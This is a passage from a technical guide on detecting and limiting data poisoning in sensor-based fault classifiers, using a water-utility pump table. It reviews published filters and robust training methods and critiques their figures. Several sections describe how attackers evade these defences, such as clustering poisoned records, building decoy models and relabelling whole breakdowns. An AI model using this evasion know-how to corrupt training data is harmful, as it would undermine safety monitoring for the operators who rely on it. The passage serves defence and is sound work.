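Every filter flags some clean records, and these can outnumber the poisoned records it catches. Suppose 2% of the 100,000 records in a training table are poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones removes 1,800 of the 2,000 poisoned records and 4,900 of the 98,000 clean ones. That leaves 93,300 records, of which 200 (0.2%) are poisoned. The filter has cut the poison rate by about 90%, but 73% of the records it removed were clean.

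The same filter removes more clean records for each poisoned one when the poison rate is lower. At a rate of 0.1%, it would remove 90 poisoned records and 4,995 clean ones. With no attack, it would remove 5,000 clean records at every retraining.

Losing 5% of the clean records does little harm if the losses are spread evenly. But most filters look for unusual records, and faults are unusual. If 5% of the clean records are faults, as in the pump table, there are 4,900 of them. That equals the number of clean records the filter removes, so in the worst case it could delete every fault. In a milder case, 60% of the clean records it removes are faults:

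| | Before the filter | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Clean normal records | 93,100 | 1,960 | 91,140 |
| Clean faults | 4,900 | 2,940 | 1,960 |

If the filter deletes a random share d of the faults, an ideal classifier gives a row a score of at least 0.5 only when the row's true fault probability p(x) is at least 1/(2 − d). For d = 0.6, that threshold is 0.714, the same as after an attacker relabels 30% of the faults, so the filter could lower recall as much as that attack would.

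Recall falls further if the deleted faults are all of one kind. Suppose stuck valves account for 90 of the 500 faults in the pump test set, and the original classifier caught 81 of them. If the filter deletes every stuck-valve record from the training table and the new classifier misses all 90, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.74, while accuracy falls only from 0.985 to 0.977.

A quota for each class limits how many fault records a filter can delete, but it also limits how much poison the filter can remove. For example, if an attacker relabels 400 normal rows in the pump table as faults, 2,400 rows carry the fault label. A filter that removes the most suspicious 5% of each class can delete only 120 of them, which leaves at least 280 wrong labels.

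### Range and physical checks

The simplest filter checks each row against fixed rules. The utility lists each sensor's possible range, the fastest plausible change between two readings, and the equations that link the columns. It then removes or reviews any row that breaks a rule. The filter needs no labels or trained model, and it would stop crude poison, such as the out-of-range trigger that Nassiri and colleagues used.

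The method works only if an attacker can't make the columns agree with each other. Someone who controls only the level gauge may be unable to do this, but someone with write access to the historian can change the level and both flows together. The method also doesn't catch flipped labels.

Small changes can also go undetected if they stay within the tolerance allowed for ordinary meter error. Suppose the check allows a mismatch of 2 centimetres between the tank level and the flows over ten minutes. An attacker who adds 1 centimetre to every change in level stays within the limit, but after a day of 144 readings the recorded level is 1.44 metres too high. Comparing totals over the whole day would reveal the error. In a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres, 1.44 metres is 72 cubic metres of water that the flow meters never recorded. But an inflow meter that reads 3 cubic metres an hour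 too low creates the same discrepancy, so an engineer still has to find out whether the cause is an attack or a faulty meter.

Koh and colleagues made their poisoned records obey the basic limits of each dataset, because they assumed a defender would throw out any that didn't, and their attacks still worked. They note that a poisoned record could stay within all of these limits and still look wrong to a human expert.

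### Removing outliers

An outlier filter gives every record a score for how unusual it is, discards the records with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The utility has to fit the filter to the table as it stands, poison included. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters, each of which discarded 5% of every class:

| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | Records far from the average of their class |
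| Slab | Records far from their class average along the line that joins the two averages |
| Loss | Records that a model trained on the whole table fits badly |
| SVD | Records that the table's main directions of variation reconstruct badly |
| Nearest neighbours | Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

None of the earlier attacks tested got past these five filters. Three new attacks, designed with the filters in mind, added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean set. For Enron, which has 4,137 training emails, that meant adding 124 emails, fewer than the filters discarded. The error of a spam classifier still rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%. An attack counted as successful only if it did serious damage whichever of the five filters the defender used.

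The attacks get past the nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters by placing poisoned records close together. An unusual record surrounded by five others like it has a short distance to its fifth neighbour. A cluster can also pull the main directions of variation, which SVD finds, towards itself. Fitting a cluster reduces a model's total training loss more than fitting a single unusual record, so the cluster's loss stays low.

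An attacker loses little by clustering poisoned records. Koh and colleagues consider two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, with a filter that keeps only records inside a fixed convex region (one without dents or holes). They prove that if an attacker can produce a model with many different poisoned records in that region, the attacker can produce the same model with just two, one per class, each repeated as often as needed. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't stop this, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

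The L2 and slab filters resist clusters of poisoned records better, because a class average hardly moves when only 3% of the data is poisoned. But this stability also lets an attacker calculate how far from the average a record can lie without being discarded, then search for the most harmful records within that limit.

An attacker can also evade a defense that discards the records with the highest loss. They first find a "decoy" model that fits the training data well but makes many errors on test data. They then look for poisoned records that lead the training algorithm to the decoy, and keep only those with low loss under the decoy.

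This is the main objection to outlier removal, and a serious one, but the 24% isn't a forecast for a water plant. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's procedure. The Enron dataset also has 5,116 columns, more than it has training emails, and Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to exploit overfitting in such data. A pump table with six columns and 40,000 rows gives an attacker much less overfitting to exploit. Clustering the poisoned records should still carry over easily, because readings taken minutes apart form clusters anyway.

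### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Outlier filters judge mainly whether a record's readings are unusual. To catch flipped labels, a filter can instead compare each record's label with the labels of similar records. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed the following steps:

1. For each training record, find the k most similar other records.
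2. Find the most common label among them and the share η' that carry it.
3. If η' is at least a chosen threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, give the record that label.
4. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

The method assumes that an attacker flips labels deep inside a class, where flips do the most damage and the neighbouring records still have correct labels.

Paudice and colleagues tested relabelling on breast cancer records, spam emails and images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. They trained a linear classifier on 100 records from each dataset. Their attacker knew the training data and the classifier, and flipped labels one at a time, each time choosing the one that did the most harm. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rose to 2.8 times its clean value on the cancer data, 6.0 times on the digits and 4.5 times on the spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its clean value on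 the cancer and spam data and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

They set the threshold η to 0.5. With two classes, the more common label among the neighbours always has a share of at least 0.5, so step 4 never applies and the method replaces the entire label column with the neighbours' votes. A higher threshold changes fewer labels, but in their tests it also gave less protection. They chose k using 100 trusted validation records that the attacker couldn't alter, so the utility would need a small table of hand-checked labels.

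Relabelling records by a vote of their nearest neighbours works very well on scattered errors, because the correct labels nearby outvote them. But if an attacker concentrates the flips until 60% of the labels in a region are wrong, the filter changes correct labels to match the wrong majority. A vote of five neighbours raises the share of wrong labels to 68%, and a vote of 15 raises it to 79%.

Paudice and colleagues expected the method to wrongly relabel similar numbers of genuine records in each class, which would do little harm. This balance is unlikely when faults are rare, because a kind of fault with too few training rows always loses the vote, and relabelling then removes its label from the table.

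### When the neighbours are the same event

Near-duplicate rows help a neighbour check when the wrong labels are scattered, because the rows just before and after a flipped one still have the correct label. Exact duplicates are even more useful. If two identical rows have different labels, either one of the labels is wrong or the readings can't separate the classes. An engineer who deletes duplicates, as Nassiri and colleagues did before sampling, should therefore compare the labels first.

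This advantage becomes a weakness when an attacker poisons a run of consecutive rows. For example, an attacker might relabel a whole eight-hour breakdown as normal. Its 48 rows resemble each other more than anything else in the table, so with k = 10 nearly every row has ten neighbours with the same wrong label. Because the labels agree, the check changes nothing.

A larger k doesn't solve this. Each of the 48 poisoned rows has 47 wrongly labelled neighbours, so outvoting them takes at least 48 correctly labelled ones, which means a k of at least 95. But at k = 95, neighbours would also outvote the correct labels of a genuine fault that has happened only once and lasted eight hours, by 48 to 47. A neighbour check can't distinguish the two cases, because both are groups of 48 rows whose labels disagree with those of the surrounding rows.

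A better remedy is to ignore neighbours from the same day or the same breakdown. Each relabelled row is then checked against rows from other breakdowns, most of which still have the correct label. This fails if no similar breakdown has occurred or if the attacker has relabelled all the similar ones.

An attacker can also choose which labels to flip in order to change the nearest-neighbour vote. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm for doing this against a nearest-neighbour classifier, with a proven guarantee on how close it comes to the best attack. The algorithm doesn't target relabelling, but relabelling relies on the same vote.

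### Rejecting records that lower a trusted score

Instead of judging how a record looks, a utility can measure what it does to the classifier. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a method first proposed for spam filters, adds one suspect record at a time to the training data and checks whether performance on held-out records gets worse. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a version that works like this:

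1. Draw several small random samples of the training table.
2. Train a classifier on each sample, with and without the suspect record.
3. Measure how much the record lowers performance on the trusted records, averaged over the samples.
4. Reject the record if the loss exceeds a threshold based on the average negative impact of the training records.

The number of classifiers to train grows in proportion to the number of records. With ten samples and one second per classifier, checking all 40,000 rows of the pump table would take more than four and a half days. Paudice and colleagues mention a faster approach that estimates each record's impact from the trained model's equations, without retraining.

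RONI assumes that each poisoned record does measurable harm by itself. On 1,000 trusted records, the smallest possible change in accuracy is 0.1 percentage points, and most single records won't change any prediction. In Alparslan's tests, for example, a single wrong record barely affected logistic regression. A few hundred such records can do serious damage together even though each would pass RONI on its own.

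Testing whole days or whole breakdowns would reduce both problems. A year of pump data has 365 days, so the utility would need only a few thousand training runs. The test would also measure the combined effect of poison concentrated in one day, but it would still miss poison spread thinly over the year.

The trusted records also have to include the kinds of cases the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. If they contain no stuck valves, poison that hides stuck valves does not lower the score. Genuine stuck-valve rows may even look harmful, because they can cause false alarms on the trusted records but have no stuck valves there to detect correctly. A variant called tRONI measures the effect only on the prediction under attack, but a utility rarely knows in advance which prediction that is. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* also presents an attack, StingRay, that exploits the limits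 of RONI and two other defences.

### Labels that other models dispute

A less demanding check compares each record's label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that record. Northcutt and Jiang (2019) developed the best-known version in *Confident Learning*. The utility splits the table into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been held out once.

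The method then sets a threshold for each class equal to the average probability that the models give that class on records with its label. If records labelled as faults have an average fault probability of 0.80, a record labelled normal with a fault probability of 0.85 is probably a mislabelled fault. The last step, described in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), removes such records from the training data.

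Using the class average as the threshold helps when an attacker flips labels at random in one direction. If the attacker relabels a random share f of the faults as normal, an ideal model's fault probabilities all shrink by a factor of 1 − f. The threshold shrinks by the same factor because it is the average of those probabilities over the rows still labelled as faults. The method therefore flags the same relabelled rows as it would without the shrinkage. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would miss more of them as f grew.

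A relabelled fault still goes undetected if the model's predicted probability that it is a fault is below the average for that class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists this as one of two kinds of error. The other occurs when the model is too confident about a wrong class.

Northcutt and Jiang report that confident learning outperformed seven competing methods on CIFAR, an image benchmark. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared the method with a review of 40,000 scanned pages, in which 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. At its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label found between 23.5% and 38.4% of them, depending on the model, and between 38% and 53% of those flags were right. These were accidental errors in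 images, so the figures may not apply to poisoned sensor tables, but they show that the method can miss most wrong labels even when nobody is trying to hide them.

Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the record's true class. An attacker who picks records by their readings breaks this assumption. If most of the labels in some region are flipped, all five classifiers learn the wrong class there, and their predictions match the flipped labels.

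A relabelled breakdown has the same effect if the utility shuffles the rows before splitting them. Each classifier then trains on about 38 of the 48 poisoned rows and predicts the labels of the other ten from near-copies with the same wrong label. The utility should keep all the rows from a breakdown in the same part, so that the classifier that checks them has trained only on other breakdowns.

### A shifting boundary in a grid-event classifier

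In *Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements*, Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad used real power grid data and looked for signs of poisoning in the trained classifier instead of in single records.

The data came from two micro-PMUs, sensors on a local distribution line that typically report voltage and current 120 times a second. A support vector machine classifies events, such as a capacitor switching on, by whether they began on that line or elsewhere in the grid. Its inputs are correlations between measurements, such as voltage at one sensor and reactive power at the other.

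Kamal and colleagues attacked classifiers with poisoned records built by the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues, assuming the attacker knew everything about the classifier. Classifiers with curved decision boundaries lost more accuracy than those with straight ones. For straight boundaries, a lower limit on each record's weight gave more protection.

For the detection test, they used a training set of 250 events, 16% of them poisoned. Each event had two columns, so the classifier's boundary was a line on a flat plot. They left out 40 events at random, retrained the classifier and measured the share of the plot's area where the predicted class had changed. They repeated this 100 times and kept the largest change, which was 0.054 for the poisoned set and 0.014 for a clean one. Any alarm threshold from 0.03 to 0.05 would separate the two.

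The reasoning is that poisoned records have a strong effect on the boundary, so it moves further when some of them are missing. For comparison, the researchers tried DBSCAN, which groups records that lie close together and treats the rest as outliers. It marked too many good events as outliers to be useful, although the researchers show this only in a plot, without counts.

They also varied how many events they left out. The largest change grew steadily until they left out 16% of the set, then grew about as slowly as for clean data. Since 16% is also the poison rate, they propose using the point where growth slows to estimate the number of poisoned records.

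That estimate needs more evidence. A break in the slope would make sense if the test tried every possible subset, because once 16% or more of the events are left out, at least one subset would exclude all 40 poisoned events. But there are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to choose 40 events out of 250. A random choice of 40 leaves out about six poisoned events on average, and even the best of a few hundred such choices would rarely leave out more than about 13. So it isn't clear why the slope should break at the poison rate, and the researchers report the break for only one rate.

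The detection result is more convincing. Kamal and colleagues say the method needs no correct labels, but choosing a threshold between 0.014 and 0.054 requires some idea of how far the boundary moves when the data is clean. The boundary might also move a lot on a clean table if a few rare faults determine part of it. An alarm also doesn't identify the poisoned records, so the utility would still have to find them or go back to an older copy of its data.

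### A language model as label checker

In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to check for flipped labels. They used three public datasets of readings from phones and watches, labelled with activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. They gave the model a stretch of readings with a flipped label and asked whether the label was wrong and what it should be. Each stretch had 100 readings in MotionSense and HHAR, and 500 in WISDM.

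The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, the first two of which are now several generations old. The table shows the share of flipped labels that each model detected without being given any examples and, in brackets, the share of those that it then corrected.

| Model | MotionSense | HHAR | WISDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 (0.20) | 0.83 (0.28) | 0.97 (0.13) |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 (0.97) | 0.97 (0.90) | 1.00 (0.83) |
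| Gemini | 0.90 (0.26) | 0.93 (0.32) | 0.97 (0.16) |

With three examples of each activity in the prompt, all three models scored 1.00 on both measures for every dataset.

Mithsara and colleagues tested only poisoned samples, so these scores don't measure false alarms. A program that answered "poisoned" every time would also detect 100% of them. Without examples, GPT-3.5 and Gemini usually rejected the label but seldom gave the right one, which is some reason to suspect that they would also reject correct labels. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't calculate how many good records such a filter would remove or relabel.

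The paper's definitions would also have caused trouble if it had included clean samples. In standard use, a false negative is a poisoned record that the check misses, and a true negative is a clean record that it passes. The paper's text swaps the two, although one of its tables uses them correctly. The text then defines accuracy as the sum of true positives and true negatives, divided by the total number of records.

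Suppose a check examines 100 poisoned and 900 clean records, catches 90 of the poisoned ones and correctly passes 855 of the clean ones. Its accuracy is (90 + 855)/1,000 = 0.945. With the swapped definitions, the formula adds the 90 caught and 10 missed poisoned records, giving (90 + 10)/1,000 = 0.10. Those are all the poisoned records, so the result is always the poison rate, however good or bad the check is.

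The slip doesn't seem to have affected the reported scores. The swapped formula would always give 1.00 on poisoned samples alone, but several scores are lower. The paper's experiments section defines the measure as the share of poisoned samples detected, which is recall.

Each score appears to rest on just 30 cases per dataset, one for each pairing of the six activities with a wrong label, so GPT-3.5's 0.90 on MotionSense is 27 out of 30. Even 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%. The detailed results also contradict some of the perfect scores. Given one example per activity, GPT-4 and Gemini both changed a false "downstairs" label on MotionSense to "walking" when the person was going upstairs, but the summary lists a correction score of 1.00 for both.

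In tests by Mithsara and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier matched GPT-4's best correction score of 1.00 on MotionSense and HHAR, and scored lower only on WISDM, at 0.63. They nevertheless conclude that GPT-4 outperformed the traditional methods on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour classifier took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 12 to 25 seconds for GPT-4. However, it was trained on 40,915 labelled samples per activity, whereas GPT-4 needed three examples at most.

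A language model may be most useful where such examples are scarce. For the pump station, 400 prompts of 100 rows each would cover the training table in under three hours. But while a general model's training data gives it a rough basis for recognizing walking in accelerometer readings, it has no comparable basis for recognizing how one station's motor current behaves when the pump clogs. The utility would have to supply trusted examples, and it would be sending operational data to an outside company.

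### Attackers who know the filter

A filter that stops existing attacks may still fail against an adaptive one, and the evidence on this for tables is patchy. Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences against poisoning into six families, all from research on images. For the filters discussed here and in earlier experiments on tables and sensors, the tests compare as follows:

| Filter | Attack designed to pass it | Data | Result |
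|---|---|---|---|
| Five outlier filters | Yes, by Koh and colleagues | Text as word counts, images | Error on Enron rose from 3% to 24% |
| Spectral Signatures | Yes, by Pleiter and colleagues | Public tables | Filter mostly failed |
| Detector that screens its own training data | Yes, by Kravchik and colleagues | Water-plant readings | Attacker hid six or seven of seven attacks on SWaT |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Not by Paudice and colleagues | Medical records, spam, digits | Worked against an attack that ignored it |
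| Boundary shift | Not by Kamal and colleagues | Grid events | Detected an attack that ignored it |
| Language model | Not by Mithsara and colleagues | Wearable sensors | Detected simple label flips |

The water-plant result is the most relevant for utilities because the attacker had to get every false reading past the detector before it could enter the training data. Paudice and colleagues did not study attackers who try to avoid detection or who make their flipped records support each other, and left both cases to future work.

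Poison aimed at a subgroup can defeat filters it was not designed to evade. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) examines TRIM, a method that repeatedly trains a model and discards the records the model fits worst. In one illustration, a subgroup has 20 genuine records and the attacker adds 30 poisoned ones. The model fits the poisoned records because there are more of them, so the genuine records have the higher loss and TRIM discards them, leaving only poisoned records in the subgroup. The paper also finds that such attacks can defeat SEVER, a related method that looks at how strongly each record influences the model, and two filters designed to counter backdoors.

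Subgroup attacks work on tabular classifiers. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) tested them on Adult, a table of census incomes, against logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. The attacker aimed to produce a model that misclassified every member of the chosen subgroup. These results don't establish how often TRIM or SEVER would fail on a table of sensor readings.

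The obvious adaptive attack on neighbour checks and disputed-label filters is to relabel whole events, and this would be easy to test. A researcher could relabel four of the 36 attacks in SWaT as normal, run each filter on the training table, and count how many relabelled rows it finds and how many correctly labelled attack rows it removes. Running each filter twice, once with neighbours and cross-validation folds drawn at random and once with each attack's rows kept together, would show how much keeping them together helps.

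## Training methods that limit the damage

Filters have to find the poisoned records, but a breakdown relabelled as normal can look too ordinary to detect. Other methods keep every record and limit how much harm any single one can do during training. A few of these methods are proven to prevent a certain amount of poison from changing a classifier's answer. The rest have only been tested, and their results may not hold against a new attack.

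### One record, one vote

Suppose the pump utility splits its 40,000 training rows into 21 parts, trains a classifier on each part and lets the 21 classifiers vote on every new row. Each training row is in exactly one part, so flipping its label can change only one classifier and at most one vote on each new row.

If 15 classifiers vote "fault" and six vote "normal", four flipped labels can move at most four votes. The result is then 11 to 10, which is still a fault. A fifth flip could turn it into 10 to 11. If the winning class has a votes and the other has b, then m flips can't change the answer as long as

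a − m > b + m

So m must be less than half the lead. The guarantee holds for any choice of labels, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifiers.

The guarantee also works in reverse, and a utility would use it that way because it only sees the vote after any poisoning. If that vote is 15 to 6 and the attacker flipped at most four labels, the clean table would have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong for other reasons.

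The proof requires each classifier to depend only on its own part of the table. If an engineer uses the labels of the whole table to choose which columns to keep, one flipped label can influence all 21 classifiers. Training also has to be repeatable, with fixed random seeds. Rows are usually assigned to parts with a hash, a fixed formula that turns a row's readings into a number that looks random. The remainder after dividing that number by 21 determines the part. An attacker who changes a row's readings can also move the row from one part to another, which affects two votes.

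The main weakness is that the guarantee covers very little poison. Even a unanimous vote of 21 classifiers tolerates only ten flipped labels, or 0.025% of the pump table. To tolerate 400 flips (1%), the utility would need at least 801 classifiers, each trained on about 50 rows that include two or three faults.

Splitting the data also makes rare faults harder to detect. With 21 parts, each classifier trains on about 1,905 rows, including about 95 faults, which may be enough to learn to detect a clogged pump. But a kind of fault with only ten training rows reaches at most ten classifiers. At least 11 are trained without it, so the majority vote will miss it unless it resembles some other fault.

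If the hash scatters the 48 rows of a relabelled breakdown at random, they reach about 19 of the 21 parts, so one false log entry can corrupt nearly every classifier. The utility can prevent this by assigning all the rows from a breakdown to the same part, so that relabelling it affects only one vote. But if the table has 40 breakdowns, each classifier then learns from only about two of them.

### Twenty-one forests on four tables

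Most earlier ensembles of this kind were neural networks for images, often with hundreds or thousands of models. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues tested ensembles of 3 to 21 random forests on tabular data. They used four datasets with balanced classes: musk molecules, Android apps, spam and signs of diabetic eye disease. They flipped 10% to 35% of the training labels at random. The accuracies shown here are percentages averaged over five runs.

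| Dataset (training records) | Forests | Clean | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (1,628) | 1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| | 3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 75.7 |
| | 21 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Android malware (11,607) | 1 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| | 3 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 84.0 |
| | 21 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Spam (2,901) | 1 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 88.8 | 77.5 |
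| | 3 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| | 21 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| Eye disease (864) | 1 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 |
| | 3 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 62.3 | 58.6 |
| | 21 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 58.3 |

At a 35% poisoning rate, 21 forests were 6 to 20 points more accurate than a single forest. At 10%, they were more accurate on only two of the four datasets, and on clean data they were 1.7 to 4.8 points less accurate. Three forests look like the better choice at low poisoning rates, since they beat the single forest on all four datasets at 10% and were at most 1.5 points less accurate on clean data.

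These results are empirical. Anisetti and colleagues mention that such ensembles can carry a guarantee but don't calculate one. A guarantee wouldn't explain their gains, because flipping 35% of the musk labels makes about 570 labels wrong, and 21 votes can tolerate only ten.

The gains probably come from averaging. Suppose each of the 21 models copies the label of the nearest row in its own part of the data. With 35% random flips, each model is wrong 35% of the time in a region where every row truly belongs to one class. If their errors are independent, a majority of the 21 is wrong only 7.7% of the time. Averaging also made 15 neighbours safer than three. Both methods fail when an attacker flips most of the labels in one region, but Anisetti and colleagues tested only random flips.

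Their way of splitting the data also weakens the guarantee. They hash the rows into groups and then deal each group's rows out to the forests in turn, so that the training sets are equal in size. Flipping a label doesn't move any rows, because the hash uses only the readings. But adding or deleting one row shifts all the later rows in its group to different forests, so a single injected record could change every vote.

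They also corrupted readings instead of labels, by setting them to zero, moving them out of range or replacing them with values typical of the opposite class. A single forest lost only 0.4 points on average. There was almost no damage for splitting to repair, so it just made the forests less accurate.

### Training against a label flipper

Adversarial training originally meant training a model on inputs altered by an evasion attack, so that it learns to resist them. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, apply the idea to labels. Their method, FLORAL, pits a support vector machine with a curved boundary against a simulated attacker:

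1. Train the machine on the labels as they are.
2. Rank the training records by how much weight they have in the boundary.
3. Take a fixed number of the heaviest records and flip the labels of half of them, chosen at random.
4. Adjust the weights by one small step towards a machine that fits these labels.
5. Discard the flips and go back to step 2.

A record that gains a lot of weight is likely to have its label flipped in the next round, so the boundary can't depend on it. If the table is already poisoned, some of the simulated flips restore correct labels. Bal and colleagues report that the flips corrected 25–35% of the poisoned labels.

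Their main test uses an artificial dataset with 2,000 points and two columns. They flipped the labels of points far from a straight boundary and measured accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.907 | 0.768 |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.900 | 0.717 |
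| The same, with records weighted by a measure of local structure | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.690 |
| The same, after relabelling by nearest neighbours | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.721 |
| The same, after removing outliers with DBSCAN | 0.941 | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.697 |
| The same, corrected for random flips | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.693 |
| Neural network | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.647 |
| Neural network trained on inputs altered by PGD | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.655 |

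FLORAL leads by 0.2 points at 5% poison and ties with two other methods at 10%. At 25% it leads by 4.7 points, but its own score has dropped by almost 20 points. Small differences mean little here, because FLORAL scored 0.917 at 15%, higher than at 10%. The PGD row shows that training against altered inputs doesn't protect a network from wrong labels.

FLORAL's advantage nearly disappeared on a set of 50,000 film reviews. With 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL scored 0.890 and an ordinary support vector machine scored 0.889.

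Bal and colleagues also prove that training will settle at a balance point between model and attacker if it starts close enough to that point and takes small enough steps. The theorem gives no limit on how much accuracy a real attacker could destroy. FLORAL also withstood the alfa attack in their tests, but they acknowledge that other attacks might work better. An attack designed against FLORAL itself is an obvious candidate.

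### SecureLearn

Filtering and adversarial training can also be combined. Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Birmingham City University, does this with a method called SecureLearn:

1. Find each record's seven nearest neighbours and give it their most common label, if at least 40% of them share it.
2. Remove records that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
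3. Calculate how much each column matters to the model.
4. Copy records near the decision boundary, shift their readings slightly and train on the copies as well.

Like other filters, the first two steps can miss a relabelled breakdown and delete rare faults.

The fourth step, feature-oriented adversarial training, may not do what its name suggests. It shifts a reading by 0.01 × sign(importance × reading + 0.001). A column's importance is never negative. If its readings are never negative either, as with pixel brightness, the formula always adds 0.01, regardless of which direction would fool the model. If the data was centred on zero first, the direction depends on the sign of the reading, which also has little to do with the model's weak points.

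Paracha tested SecureLearn on random forests, decision trees, naive Bayes and neural networks, using a small table of iris flowers and two sets of handwritten digits. One attack flipped labels at random, another added a cluster of poisoned records, and the third, which Paracha designed, changed the labels of outliers. The lowest scores for random forests were a recall of 84.19% and an F1 of 81.54%, both under the outlier attack at a 20% poisoning level.

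For decision trees, the thesis's abstract gives a lowest recall of 78.20% and a lowest F1 of 7.80%. The F1 is almost certainly a misprint. If both figures came from the same test, precision would have to be about 4%, but the abstract reports that SecureLearn reduced the share of false alarms among all alarms to 0.06. Also, when classes are about equal in size, a model with an average recall of 78% is right about 78% of the time, so its average F1 can't be close to 8%. A digit is probably missing, and the intended figure may be 78.0% or 77.80%.

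The abstract's claim that accuracy stayed above 90% for every model could also mislead, because recall for naive Bayes on one set of digits fell to 57%. With ten classes of similar size, accuracy should then be about 57% too. The figures would be consistent if Paracha scored each digit separately against all the others and averaged the results. Each mistake would then count in only two of the ten scores, so an error rate of 43% would give an average accuracy of 91.4%.

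### Adversarial training on a data stream

Models that update with every new record leave little time to clean the data first. *Online AutoML*, from October 2026, tested adversarial training on five such models with IoTID20, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. The defence applies the same kind of attack to each training batch, whether or not it is already poisoned, and trains on both versions. The table shows accuracy under label flipping, without and with the defence.

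| Model | No poison | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.058 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.942 → 0.942 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.703 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0.898 → 0.429 | 0.191 → 0.296 | 0.058 → 0.543 |
| Streaming random patches | 0.936 → 0.112 | 0.286 → 0.153 | 0.055 → 0.906 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.942 → 0.123 | 0.839 → 0.076 | 0.058 → 0.058 |

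The defence seriously harmed four of the five models when there was no poison. At 40% poison, it helped only one model, which remained useless. The headline result is a score of 0.906 for streaming random patches, a method that combines many trees, when every label was wrong.

That success probably comes from flipping labels twice. If an attacker has reversed every label, the defence reverses them again and gives the model a correctly labelled copy of the data. On clean data, the same step adds wrong labels. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, though the paper doesn't state what share of the labels the defence flips.

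Many of the undefended scores are also less impressive than they look. A model that always predicts the larger class would have an accuracy of 0.942 and a weighted F1 of 0.914. Both Hoeffding trees have exactly these scores on clean data and at 40% poison, and they seem robust because they never learned to separate the classes.

The second attack added random noise of up to 10% of each column's range. Even with noise in every record, all five undefended models stayed above 0.93 accuracy. The best defended model had an F1 of 0.933, compared with 0.937 without the defence. The defence clearly helped only the leveraging bagging model at 40% poison, raising its accuracy from 0.607 to 0.904. The paper leaves repeated runs to future work, so even this gain may be due to chance.

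Drift alarms didn't help locate the poison either. The most sensitive detector raised 13 alarms on the undefended Hoeffding tree both when the labels were clean and when 40% of them were flipped. Under label flipping, no alarm coincided with a flipped record.

### A limit on the average damage

The vote of 21 classifiers gives a proof for one prediction at a time, while a certified bound limits the average damage to a whole model, whatever poison the attacker adds. The best-known example comes from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), which considers a defender who filters the data and then trains on what remains.

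Let C(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the clean training records, and W(θ) the largest loss that any record allowed by the filter could have under θ. The attacker adds poisoned records equal to a share a of the clean set. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so its total can't exceed that of any other model θ, which is at most C(θ) + a × W(θ). The loss on clean records is only part of the total, so it has the same limit:

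clean loss of the trained model ≤ C(θ) + a × W(θ)

The utility can try any θ and keep the lowest limit. Suppose one model has a clean loss of 0.10 and a worst possible loss of 6. At a = 0.03, the limit is 0.28. A model with smaller weights might have a clean loss of 0.15 and a worst possible loss of 3, which lowers the limit to 0.24. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified record has a loss of at least 1, so a limit of 0.24 means the trained model misclassifies at most 24% of the clean records.

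The proof needs several assumptions:

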